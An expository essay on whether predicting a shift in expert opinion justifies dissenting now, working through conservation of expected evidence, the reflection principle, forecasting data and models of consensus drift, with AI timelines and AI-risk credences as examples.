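# Predicted shifts in expert opinion as a reason to dissent now

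## The argument and the terms it uses

Early dissent is the practice of departing from expert opinion because one expects that opinion to change. Early dissenters claim that most experts will think differently in ten years, and that anyone who can foresee this has no reason to wait. They need not claim to know the subject better than the experts do. The argument draws on the principle in probability theory that a rational person cannot expect their own opinion to shift, on average, in a particular direction. It also draws on the philosophical debate over how far people should defer to those who are better informed.

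An everyday example shows why the idea is appealing. A woman wants to buy a house and has ordered a structural survey, due next week. Today she puts the chance that the foundations are sound at 70%, but she says she is certain the survey will lower her estimate to about 20%. Her friends will find this odd and ask why, if she trusts surveyors and knows where this one's report will leave her, she is still at 70%. Perhaps she has already seen the cracks and no longer really believes the 70% figure. It would not be odd for her to say only that the survey will probably change her estimate a lot, but that she cannot tell in which direction.

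People sometimes reach a conclusion before they admit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, begins *We Change Our Minds Less Often Than We Think* with a study of 24 people choosing between job offers. Researchers asked them how likely they were to take one job over the other. Their average confidence in the predicted choice was only 66%, yet 23 of the 24 took the job they had rated likelier. Yudkowsky concluded that once he could guess his own answer, he had in all probability already decided. The sample is tiny, and in other research on self-prediction, people went against their own forecasts about a quarter of the time even when they had been 90 to 100% confident. Also, people choose which job to take, but they don't choose the state of a house's foundations. Still, the survey and the job offers both give reason to suspect that someone who foresees changing their mind should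 already have done so.

### The argument in four steps

The argument for early dissent extends that suspicion from one person to a whole field.

1. A rational person's credence has no expected change. Anyone who expected to end up more confident would already be more confident.
2. Expert consensus should meet the same standard. Or, if that standard does not suit a group, an outsider should defer to the experts' later view, which will rest on better information than their present one.
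3. The outsider can predict how the consensus will shift.
4. So the outsider should hold the shifted view now.

The best-known statement of the first premise is Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A person's credence before seeing a piece of evidence must equal the average of the credences they might hold afterwards, weighted by the probability of each. The proof takes a few lines of probability theory. A reader commenting on the essay put the intuition more briefly, writing that the expected change is zero, "for if you expected change you would have already changed".

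The second premise comes in two versions. In the first, the experts are at fault because their consensus is shifting in a direction anyone can foresee and they have failed to take account of this. The dissenter corrects that failure. In the second, the experts may be doing everything right, but they will know more later, so an outsider who wants to follow the best available judgement should follow the one they will reach then.

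A theorem in economics comes close to the second version. In *Disagreement is unpredictable*, Hanson (2002) considered two rational people with a common prior, meaning they would hold the same credences if they had the same information. He proved that neither can tell the other whether the other's future estimate will be above or below the speaker's present one. For the outsider, this closely resembles step 4. If I announce that the experts will end up above my own estimate, and we share a prior, then my estimate is too low and I should raise it until the expected gap is gone. The theorem does not require me to close a gap between my estimate and what the experts think today.

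Suppose the experts' average credence in some claim is 20%. An outsider thinks there is a 75% chance that the average will be 40% in five years and a 25% chance that it will still be 20%. The outsider's expected value for the later average is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20%, or 35%. On this argument, the outsider's own credence should therefore be 35%, which is well above today's consensus but below 40%, the most likely future average. The first premise concerns the average over possible futures, so it gives no support for adopting the most likely future opinion outright.

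### Credence, expected change and consensus

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 (certainty that it is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences must be consistent with each other, so someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow must have a credence of 0.7 in no rain. Philosophers often relate credences to bets. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) uses the standard device of a ticket that pays a fixed sum if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. To someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain, 30 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains.

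The expected change in a credence, or in any other quantity, is the average of its possible changes, weighted by their probabilities. A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value, given present information, equals its present value, so its expected change is zero. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. If she has $100 and bets a dollar on a fair coin toss, she will have either $101 or $99 afterwards, with equal probability. The average is $100, which is what she has now.

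A fair game need not be symmetrical, though. Suppose another game pays the gambler $1 with probability 0.9 and costs her $9 with probability 0.1. The expected change is 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $9, which is again zero. Her money is a martingale in this game too, even though it has a 90% chance of going up each round. Similarly, if a rational person's credence is a martingale, its expected change is zero, but the direction of its next change may still be easy to guess.

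"Expert consensus" is a looser term. It can refer to the mean of the experts' credences, to the median (the middle value when they are put in order), or to a view that nearly all the experts share. These can differ. Suppose nine of ten experts give a claim 5% and the tenth gives it 95%. The median is 5%, the mean is 14%, and almost all the experts think the claim unlikely. If two of the nine move to 50%, the mean rises to 23% and the median stays at 5%, but it is debatable whether "almost all" still applies. A prediction that "the consensus will shift" is therefore vague unless the person making it says which of these they mean and by what date.

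To defer to someone is to set one's credence to theirs or, when one does not know theirs, to one's expectation of it. Briggs's paper gives the formal pattern. Where Cr stands for a patient's credences and A for a diagnosis, a patient who defers fully to a doctor about A satisfies

Cr(A | the doctor's credence in A is r) = r.

The vertical bar means "on the supposition that". If the patient thinks the doctor's credence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, the patient's own credence should be 0.7.

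The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that each person should stand in this relation to their own later self. He called the rule Reflection, and Briggs describes those who follow it as treating their future selves as experts. The abstract of *A Non-factualist defense of the Reflection principle* (2013) summarizes the rule as "I should now believe what I'm convinced I will believe tomorrow." The house buyer violates this rule. The second version of premise 2 has the same form but replaces the later self with the experts of some later year.

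### Why modest people and contrarians both like it

Epistemic modesty is the view that one's credence should follow that of one's epistemic peers and superiors (people as well placed to judge the question, or better placed), with no extra weight for one's own impression. Almost everyone accepts a little of it. A man who believes that bins are collected on Thursday has reason to doubt this if he sees on Tuesday that all his neighbours have put theirs out. Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues for a much stronger form, in which one's own conviction counts for no more than that of any other single peer. In his central case, two equally good judges, Adam and Beatrice, look at a tree and share every consideration, after which Adam's credence that it is an oak is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. An outsider who knew only that they were equals would settle on 0.6, and over thousands of such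 trees would make smaller errors that way than by favouring either of them. Lewis sees no reason for Adam to do otherwise just because one of the two opinions is his own. Averaging also reduces noise. In a simple model where people's errors are independent, the mean of ten guesses has about a third of the typical error of one.

Strong modesty allows people to keep forming their own judgements. Adam can still say that the tree looks 80% likely to be an oak "by my lights", as long as his credence all things considered is 0.6. For Lewis, the target is what an ideal observer with full information and perfect judgement would believe, and real people's opinions are clues to that, so strong modesty doesn't require simply counting them. If the better judges in a population lean one way, one should extrapolate the trend.

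Predicted shifts have an obvious use for a modest person, because modesty is slow. Lewis concedes that someone who waits for new information to spread among their peers will be later than someone who responds to a good argument at first sight. The delay can do great harm, and he gives the recognition of the horror of slavery as an example. He replies that the same slowness protects people from waves of mistaken sentiment, which he thinks are the more common danger. Early dissent seems to avoid this tradeoff, because the modest person still defers to experts, but to later ones, and so removes the delay. Lewis already accepts a similar idea, that a person with private evidence should adopt a discounted forecast of what the experts would think if they saw it.

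The argument is also useful to contrarians, who ordinarily have to explain why their own judgement beats that of people who have spent years on the subject. Lewis's test question for them is "How are you better?", and he thinks that most attempts to debunk a body of experts fail to answer it. Pointing out that economists are prone to ideological bias, for instance, achieves little if amateurs are prone to it as well. A predicted shift gives the contrarian a new answer: "I am not better, but the experts of 2035 will be, and they will agree with me." This presents the same dissent as deference to future experts.

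A modest person and a contrarian can therefore endorse the same four-line argument, but they are likely to rely on different premises. The modest person relies mainly on premise 2 and treats the forecast in premise 3 as a detail to fill in carefully. The contrarian has usually accepted premise 3 already, having held the view in question before asking where expert opinion was heading.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

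"The experts will come round" can mean at least three things: that expert opinion will change, that it will change in a direction one can name today, or, most ambitiously, that it will change towards the truth. Everyday phrases blur these meanings. Saying that a field will "catch up" or "wake up", or that somebody is "ahead of the curve", assumes that the experts' eventual opinion will be correct.

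We can usually predict safely that expert opinion will change, but that prediction gives us no reason to dissent. The gambler with the fair coin knows she won't have exactly $100 after the toss, yet this gives her no reason to count her money differently beforehand.

A forecast that names a direction is more informative, but it can mean either that a rise is more likely than a fall or that the probability-weighted average of the possible changes is above zero. Suppose the experts' mean credence is 20%, with a 90% chance of falling to 15% and a 10% chance of rising to 65%. A fall is much more likely than a rise, but the expected value is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 65% = 20%, so a person who used these numbers in the argument would end up with the experts' current view. Premise 3 must establish a non-zero expected change for step 4 to recommend any departure from that view.

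A predictable shift in expert opinion is not necessarily a shift towards the truth. Opinion can move because of new evidence or better reasoning, but also because of fashion, professional pressure, or a change in who counts as an expert, and a good forecaster can predict those shifts too. The house buyer might be certain that her credence will end up at 20% because she has noticed the cracks. She could make the same prediction with the same certainty because her brother-in-law, who wants the house himself, has hired the surveyor and can be very persuasive.

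Forecasts of when general AI will arrive illustrate the difference between predicting how opinion will shift and knowing whether the new opinion is more accurate. In 2021, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, the community on the forecasting website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. Its estimate was 2037 a year later and 2033 a year after that. Someone who predicted in 2021 that the estimate would change, and that it would move earlier, would have been right about both. But nobody could tell from the shift alone whether 2033 is closer to the truth than 2049.

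Forecasters in general did not keep moving in the same direction either. Malcolm Murray, an expert on managing AI risk, said in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (January 2026) that many people had pushed their dates further out over the past year. Daniel Kokotajlo's team had named 2027 as the most likely year for fully autonomous coding. His next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026), had the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", which early dissenters on either side might keep in mind.

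## Why a rational person's credence has no expected change

The first premise of the argument for early dissent is a theorem with a short proof. It follows from the rules of probability and an assumption about how people respond to what they learn. But people often remember a stronger claim than the proof supports, and some rational changes of mind seem at first to violate the theorem.

### The proof

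The house buyer puts the chance that her foundations are sound at 70%. Suppose there are 1,000 houses about which she would have the same evidence, and 700 of them are sound. The surveyor passes 750 of the houses, of which 675 are sound, and fails the other 250, of which 25 are sound. If her house passes, her credence should go to 675/750, or 90%. If it fails, her credence should go to 25/250, or 10%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is her original credence: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%. The average would be 70% whatever the surveyor's results, because the survey only sorts the houses into two groups, which together still contain 700 sound houses.

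In symbols, let H be the claim that the foundations are sound and E the event that the house passes. The law of total probability is

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

The left-hand side is the buyer's present credence in H. P(H | E) is her present credence in H on the supposition that the house passes. Suppose she updates by conditionalization, which means that when she learns the result, she adopts the credence she previously had on the supposition of that result. Then her credence in H will be P(H | E) after a pass and P(H | not E) after a fail, so the right-hand side is the expected value of her future credence. A survey with twenty possible results would only add terms to the sum.

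So the buyer can think a bad report is likely only if a good report would raise her credence enough to make up for the likely drop.

Yudkowsky named the result in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which opens with an example of people violating it. In 1631, Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. They took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches pretend to be virtuous. They also counted both fear and calm in prison against her. But P(H) must be a weighted average of P(H | E) and P(H | not E), so both can't be higher than P(H), and at least one of the inferences is wrong. The LessWrong reference entry on *Conservation of Expected Evidence* lists two older mathematical names for the result, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

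Philosophers usually discuss this as van Fraassen's reflection principle, the rule of deferring to one's later self. Since I rarely know what I will believe tomorrow, in practice the principle requires my credence today to equal the expected value of my credence tomorrow.

Conservation of expected evidence concerns the conditional credences a person has now, and it holds for anyone whose present credences are consistent, whatever they go on to believe. Reflection concerns the credences the person will actually have later. The two principles agree if the person expects to update as planned, but they can conflict if the person expects to forget something or to panic.

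### A bet against someone who breaks the rule

Suppose someone is 80% confident that a coming AI model will be "scary smart". If it turns out to be, they would put the probability of doom (an existential catastrophe caused by AI) at 50%, and if not, at 10%. Their credence in doom today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

Many people would instead base their number on their general sense of the danger, which may be faint while the model is still an abstraction. When pressed to be more specific, they might say 20% if the model is scary smart and 10% if it is not, which comes to 18% overall. Then the model comes out, they try it and are frightened, and their estimate rises to 50%.

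A bookmaker who foresees this reaction can make money from it. The bets involve a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. (Collecting the winnings would be difficult, but the ticket still has a price.)

1. Today the bookmaker asks the person to promise to sell him the ticket for $30 if the model turns out to be scary smart. The person expects to be at 20% in that case, which would make the ticket worth $20, so they agree.
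2. The bookmaker also buys from them, for $4, a second ticket that pays $20 if the model is not scary smart. They give that a 20% chance, so $4 is a fair price.
3. If the model is scary smart, the bookmaker buys the doom ticket for the agreed $30 and at once sells it back for $50, which the person, now at 50%, considers fair. He has gained $20 on that ticket and lost $4 on the other.
4. If the model is not scary smart, he collects $20 on the second ticket, which cost him $4.

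He makes $16 either way. Someone whose credences today were 50% and 10% would have refused the first deal, because they would have wanted at least $50 for the doom ticket.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and it is diachronic if the bets are made at different times. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) recounts that van Fraassen originally defended his principle with a diachronic Dutch book. The argument proves less than it seems to, because the bets show that a person's credences at two times disagree but not which are mistaken. The person may have been complacent at 20% or may be panicking at 50%. A bookmaker could make the same profit from a married couple who disagree about AI, by buying the ticket for $30 from the spouse who thinks it worth $20 and selling it to the other for $50, and nobody would conclude that either spouse was irrational. Van Fraassen (1995) later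 defended a generalized form of the principle without relying on Dutch books.

### Predictable directions

A rational person may know which way their credence will probably move. Suppose a woman about to open the newspaper is 99% sure that a certain candidate won yesterday's election. She should be 99% sure that her credence will rise to 100%. But she shouldn't raise it to 100% now, because there is a 1% chance that the newspaper will report that the candidate lost and her credence will fall to zero. The expected change is 0.99 × 1 point − 0.01 × 99 points, which is zero.

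The person at 42% is in a similar position. Their credence has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32.

Predictable movement of this kind is normal whenever a person thinks one outcome is more likely and expects to learn more. A forecaster who thinks a president has a 60% chance of re-election should usually also think that the next important poll is more likely to favour the president than not. If her forecasts then go from 60% to 63%, 69% and 72%, and the president wins, she may have responded to each poll exactly as she should, even though an observer might accuse her of updating too slowly. She had already allowed for good polls being likely, but they weren't certain, so each one still gave her a reason to raise her forecast.

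Forecasts for questions with a deadline show even steadier trends. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that a certain head of state will leave office. The chance that this happens within twelve months is 11.4%. After one uneventful month, with eleven to go, it is 10.5%, and it keeps falling as long as nothing happens. A good forecaster can therefore predict that she will probably lower her estimate every month. Her expected change is still zero, because the small chance of a jump to 100% each month balances the likely small reduction.

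In these examples the credence will probably move towards what the person currently thinks is true, but this isn't always so. Suppose you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there isn't one, you will pass a sign after a mile that reads "No waterfall". If there is one, you think there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is therefore 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will pass the first mile without seeing a sign, and then your estimate will rise to 10%. So you will probably become more worried about dying, even though you think you probably won't die. This can happen when evidence about whether there is a danger arrives before evidence about how serious it is.

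The averages still limit how worried the person in the boat can predictably become. They planned for a rise from 8% to 10%. If they pass the first mile, see no sign and their credence is now 50%, they must have learned something they did not expect, or they had never thought the 10% through.

An expectation that one's credence will go back and forth is harder to reconcile with the rule than an expectation that it will drift gently downwards. From 20%, the chance of rising to 30% before the question is settled is at most two in three, since otherwise the expected value would exceed 20%. From 30%, the chance of falling back to 20% is at most seven in eight. Ten such round trips in a row have a probability of less than half a percent, so a rational person would not expect to alternate that many times.

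### How far a credence can rise

The same reasoning limits how likely a large change of mind can be. If a rational person's credence is c, the probability that it will ever reach k times c is at most 1/k. For example, the chance that it will ever double is at most 50%, and the chance that it will ever grow tenfold is at most 10%.

To see why, let p be the probability that the credence ever reaches kc. Suppose the person writes down her credence when it first reaches kc or, if it never does, at the end of her inquiry. The expected value of this number is her current credence, c, because her credence is a martingale and choosing when to stop doesn't change its expected value, just as a gambler can't gain an edge in a fair game by choosing when to leave. The number is at least kc with probability p, and otherwise it is at least zero. So c is at least p × kc, and p is at most 1/k.

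This limit is a special case of an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 for any quantity that can't be negative and has no expected increase. Ramdas gives a slightly sharper version in *Proof of Ville's inequality* that accounts for jumps past the threshold. If the credence would on average be twice the threshold when it first crosses, the limit is halved. For example, a person at 1% who would cross 2% only by jumping to about 4% has at most a one in four chance of ever crossing.

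Suppose someone puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1%. If she is rational and expects to remain so, she should think it at most 50% likely that her credence will ever reach 2%, at most 10% likely that it will ever reach 10%, and at most 2% likely that it will ever reach 50%. These limits apply to her whole future, not to each year separately. They also apply to someone who is 99% sure of disaster. His credence in a good outcome is 1%, so he should think it at most 10% likely that his credence in disaster will ever fall to 90%.

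The limits are most useful for testing small numbers. Imagine a sceptic who says his credence is 0.1% and will stay there until the argument appears in a leading scientific journal. He says such a paper would raise his credence to 2%, and that there is a 10% chance of one appearing in the next five years. But 10% of 2% is 0.2%, so his credence should already be at least 0.2%, twice what he stated, even before counting the futures in which no paper appears. To keep the 0.1%, he has to think the paper is less likely or that it would raise his credence less.

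### Why forecast dates can keep slipping

The rule applies to the probability of a claim and the mean of a quantity, but not to medians. This matters for AI because people often give their forecast as a median, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened.

Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and a perfect reasoner knows this. The chance that it arrives within 13 years is 48.7%, and within 14 years 51.2%, so her median is year 14. If the first year passes without arrival, she is in the same position a year later, so her median becomes year 15. After a second year without arrival, it becomes year 16. Her estimate is correct each time, though an observer who sees her always put the event about 14 years away may conclude that she keeps making the same mistake.

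Her other numbers have no expected change, as the proof requires. Her mean arrival date is year 20. There is a 95% chance that the first year is quiet and the mean moves to year 21, and a 5% chance that the technology arrives in year 1. The average is 0.95 × 21 + 0.05 × 1 = 20. Her probability of arrival by the end of year 14 starts at 51.2% and either falls to 48.7% or rises to 100%, and the average is again 51.2%. For the median, the same sum gives 0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × 1 = 14.3. She therefore expects her median to move later on average, and she can't correct for this by moving it today, because year 14 is when her probability of arrival passes one half.

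If she does not know the yearly chance, her median date can move later by more than a year for each year that passes without the event. Suppose she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 2%. Her median is again year 14. But each year without the event is evidence for the lower figure, and after ten such years her median is year 31, 17 years later than it was at the start.

A forecast date that keeps moving later is therefore weak evidence of bias. A predictable change in the experts' median date may give an outsider no reason to adopt the later date, but a predictable change in their average probability that the event happens by a fixed year could be a reason to disagree with them now.

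### Where the rule fails

Soon after van Fraassen proposed his principle, David Christensen and others attacked it. According to *Reflections on reflection*, they thought it had unpalatable consequences. Van Fraassen noted that most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement.

In a modern version, a man is about to take a drug that makes people believe they can fly. He knows that in an hour he will be confident that he can. Applied literally, the Reflection principle implies that he should believe it now, but he obviously shouldn't. In a more ordinary case, a nervous passenger knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise as soon as the plane leaves the ground, but this gives her no evidence about the plane's safety.

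Forgetting can have the same effect without any irrationality. In William Talbott's example, someone who has just eaten spaghetti for dinner knows that a year from now they will have forgotten the meal and will know only that they eat spaghetti about one night in ten. Their credence that they ate spaghetti that night will predictably fall from nearly 100% to about 10%, but they should not lower it today.

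Frank Arntzenius showed that a rational person can expect his credence to change just because he will lose track of time. A prisoner without a clock knows that his light will go out at midnight if a coin landed heads and stay on if it landed tails. At six in the evening, his credence in heads is 50%. At half past eleven the light will certainly still be on, but he will be unsure of the hour. If he then thinks, before considering the light, that there is a 20% chance it is past midnight, seeing the light on will lower his credence in heads to about 44%. He can work this out at six, yet his credence should still be 50% then. He has forgotten nothing important and reasons well at both times.

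The proof also doesn't cover people who can't be sure what evidence they have, because it assumes that the possible results of an inquiry don't overlap and that a person always knows which one she got. *Updating for Externalists* considers people who can have evidence without having the further evidence that it is all they have. If such people conditionalize, they can design experiments that are certain to raise their credence in a claim as high as they like, whether or not the claim is true. The paper treats this as self-delusion and concludes that these people should update by another rule, which keeps the ban on foreseeable increases but gives up conditionalization.

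In most of these cases, the person has no reason to prefer the later opinion to the present one. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, accordingly describes the 1984 principle as one about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general. With that restriction, the principle seems hard to deny, but it also becomes harder to apply, because one must first decide whether a foreseen change counts as learning.

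Limited reasoning is a different kind of exception, and it affects everyone. A person's credences obey the laws of probability only if she is certain of every mathematical truth, and nobody is. Someone asked how likely 1,763 is to be prime might say 40%, then notice two minutes later that it is 41 × 43 and say zero. Her credence changed without new evidence from outside, so the simple proof does not cover the change. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute addressed this problem with a procedure called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. They showed that its current probabilities and its expectations of its own later probabilities grow closer together the longer it runs. So an approximate form of the rule holds for at least one kind of limited reasoner, but only in the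 long run.

People also give probabilities they have barely thought about. Someone pressed for the probability that a tortoise will be the next prime minister may say one in 10^50, then reconsider and say one in 10^40. Her credence has grown by a factor of ten billion. By the 1/k limit, she should have been almost certain that such an increase would never happen, but it would be silly to tell her to return to her first number for the sake of consistency. When people notice that an earlier estimate was careless, they do better to admit it and correct the estimate than to defend it.

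The rule is also limited, even for perfect reasoners, to the changes a person can expect from her own point of view. Someone with more information can often predict her next change of mind, and that does not make her irrational. In the arithmetic example, a friend who already knows that 1,763 is 41 × 43 can predict exactly how the other person's credence will change. Predictable changes in a group's average opinion raise further complications, because a group has no single point of view.

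### How real forecasters compare

Economists have checked whether people's credences change as a rational person's would. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that requires only the sequence of a person's credences, so researchers don't need to know what evidence the person received or how they should have interpreted it.

The test compares movement with uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence. The uncertainty of a credence π is π × (1 − π), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If the credence is a martingale, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. So a rational person who changes her mind a lot should, on average, end up correspondingly more certain.

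Two tosses of a fair coin provide a simple check. Before the first toss, the credence in two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. Half the time the first toss is tails, the credence drops to zero, and the movement is 1/16. The other half of the time, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

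Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The organizers encouraged the volunteers to keep their forecasts up to date, and paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. The forecasters' credences moved 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified, and 64% of individuals showed some excess movement. The tendency was also fairly stable. Among people who made an above-average number of estimates, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to produce the same result, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a credence of 50%.

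They tested two other sources of probabilities as well:

| Source | What it covers | Movement ÷ uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer forecasters | 291 geopolitical events, 2011–2014 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, a baseball statistics website | 11,753 games, 2006–2010 | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a betting market | 286,257 sports contracts, 2006–2014 | 1.05 |

A perfect score is 1. The betting market came close, and closer (1.01) after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. The FanGraphs algorithm's probabilities moved slightly too little. The algorithm estimates a team's chances from past games in similar situations, and if it uses a piece of information at one point in the game but not later, its probabilities can change in predictable ways. They can still be well calibrated, meaning that teams given a 70% chance win about 70% of the time, so good calibration does not prove that a forecaster's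 revisions are unpredictable.

The volunteers' 20% excess movement is of limited use to early dissenters. For a single change from π to π′, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2π − 1) × (π − π′), which is positive when a credence above 50% falls or a credence below 50% rises. The excess therefore means that people tended to move back towards 50%, as though they had gone too far. Someone trying to profit from this pattern would usually bet against confident opinions rather than extrapolate them. The test is also poor at detecting a steady drift towards one particular answer, which is what most early dissenters claim to foresee, so the results neither confirm nor rule out such a drift.

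Frequent small revisions can be reasonable because movement is measured in squared changes. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that a rational person might well change their credence in an AI catastrophe by a percentage point in most weeks. One such change adds only 0.0001 to movement, and a year of weekly changes adds 0.0052. Someone who starts at 10% has an initial uncertainty of 0.09, which is also the total movement they should expect on the way to certainty. Weekly one-point changes would take about 17 years to add up to that much, the same amount that a single jump from 10% to 40% would add.

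In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) used a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets, and found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If experts share this habit, their opinion may already have moved too far after a run of minor news. An outsider would have better grounds for expecting opinion to keep moving in the same direction after a single piece of strong evidence that experts have only partly taken into account.

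## Why a group's average opinion can drift predictably

The no-drift rule doesn't stop a better-informed person from predicting someone else's change of mind, as the example of the friend who knew the factors of 1,763 showed. This leaves a gap in the argument for early dissent.

Suppose the surveyor visits the buyer's house the evening before the survey and takes a damp reading. He now thinks the house has only a 25% chance of passing, while the buyer still thinks it has a 75% chance. He knows that a pass will raise her credence in sound foundations to 90% and a fail will lower it to 10%, so he expects it to average 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10%, or 30%. Without either of them having made a mistake, she expects her credence to stay at 70% and he expects it to fall by 40 points.

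If the damp reading matters only because it helps to predict the survey result, the surveyor's credence in sound foundations is also 30%. His forecast of the buyer's opinion comes entirely from his evidence about the house, so it can't be more reliable than that evidence. If his meter is broken, he will be wrong about both the foundations and her opinion. A neighbour who knows only what the buyer knows should expect no change in her opinion on average.

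An outsider who expects expert opinion to shift therefore has to explain what he knows that the experts don't. He might know what all the other experts think, which requires no expertise in the subject. Each expert knows her own evidence, but someone who collects all their opinions may be able to work out something that none of them knows.

### Forecasters who each have part of the evidence

The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko used a model of this kind to study economic forecasts. Suppose a thousand forecasters all start with an estimate of 10 for a quantity whose true value is 20. Each then receives a private signal, which is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and average about zero across the group. Each forecaster knows her signal is unreliable, so she moves only a fraction G of the way from her old estimate towards it. The more reliable the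 signals, the closer G is to 1.

Let G be 0.4. A forecaster whose signal is 5 moves from 10 to 8, one whose signal is 20 moves to 14, and one whose signal is 35 moves to 20. The average signal is 20, so the average forecast moves to 14.

In symbols, let x be the true value, F the old average and F′ the new one. Then

F′ − F = G × (x − F), and

x − F′ = (1 − G) × (x − F).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives the remaining error in terms of the last revision:

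x − F′ = [(1 − G) / G] × (F′ − F).

An outsider who knows G and has seen the average rise from 10 to 14 can calculate that the remaining gap is (0.6 / 0.4) × 4, or 6, so the true value is 20. If the forecasters receive new signals and again close 0.4 of the gap, the average will rise by 2.4, to 16.4.

None of the forecasters can predict her own next revision. A forecaster who is now at 14 expects her next signal to be 14 on average, because that is her best estimate of the true value. The outsider, who may know less about the subject than any of them, expects it to be 20 on average, because he has in effect seen a thousand signals to her one.

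A group's average opinion can drift in a direction that an outsider can predict even when every forecaster has responded correctly to her own evidence. This is a problem for the version of the argument in which a predictable shift shows that the experts are at fault.

The outsider needs a large group because the errors of a small one might not cancel. If the errors follow a bell curve and the average of only three forecasters had moved from 10 to 14, his best estimate of the true value would be 16.7. With ten forecasters it would be 18.7, and with a thousand it would be 19.99.

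### What the model needs

The most important condition is that the forecasters don't learn from the published average. If they saw that it had moved to 14, and knew G, each of them could do the same calculation as the outsider and go straight to 20, leaving no further shift to predict. This condition is hard to meet because experts can usually find out what their colleagues think, often before anyone else does.

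Experts who learn from each other haphazardly can also give one person's opinion too much weight. Suppose a third judge, Charlie, joins Adam and Beatrice in the oak-tree example. His own impression is 0.4, like Beatrice's, so the right average is 0.53. But if Beatrice has already moved to 0.6 out of respect for Adam, and Charlie then averages 0.8, 0.6 and his own 0.4, he gets 0.6. As Lewis puts it, he has used one-and-a-half helpings of Adam's credence. An outsider who treated the movement towards 0.6 as fresh evidence and extrapolated it would make the error worse.

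The errors must also be independent. Suppose the true value was 10 all along, but every forecaster saw the same report, which wrongly gave it as 20. Each moves 0.4 of the way, and the average goes from 10 to 14, as before. The outsider applies the formula and concludes that the true value is 20, but the average will go back to 10 as better information arrives. He cannot distinguish this case from the first one by looking at the average, so he has to know where the forecasters got their information.

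News that all the experts have seen and weighed correctly produces no drift either, because they have nothing left to pool and the outsider learns nothing about the news from counting their opinions. The model therefore doesn't support extrapolating a shift that followed a widely reported event, unless people saw different parts of it or interpreted it using different knowledge.

The outsider also has to know G, and his forecast is very sensitive to it. The table shows what he should conclude from the same four-point rise for different values of G.

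| Fraction of the gap closed (G) | Gap remaining after a rise from 10 to 14 | Next revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wants to predict that the experts will end up at 30 can do so by assuming that they respond slowly. To support that assumption, he needs to measure G from earlier forecasts, which many questions don't have.

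The last column also assumes that G stays the same, which is reasonable for a quantity like inflation that keeps changing, because old information goes out of date. For such a quantity, the formula holds only on average, because unforeseeable later events also affect the error. If the quantity is fixed, each new signal counts for less because the forecasters already have the earlier ones. In the example, G would fall from 0.4 to about 0.29 and the next revision would be 1.7.

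### What economists have found

In 1987, William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, examined how forecasters revise their predictions of a fixed event, such as growth in a given year. If forecasts are efficient, one revision should not help predict the next. He found that successive revisions tended to go in the same direction.

A result like this could mean that the forecasters are irrational or only that they are incompletely informed. In a column for VoxEU, Coibion and Gorodnichenko noted that economists had long tested whether forecasters are both rational and fully informed, but had trouble telling which of the two assumptions had failed. Their model suggests a more informative test, which compares the errors in the average forecast with its most recent revisions. If everyone is fully informed, the revisions don't predict the errors. If each forecaster closes 0.4 of the gap, then for every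 point the average forecast has just moved, it should on average have another 1.5 points to go.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied this method to both individual and average forecasts of a range of economic and financial variables. They found that individuals typically overreact to news, while the consensus underreacts. The individual overreaction departs from the simple model, in which a forecaster's revision should not predict her own error.

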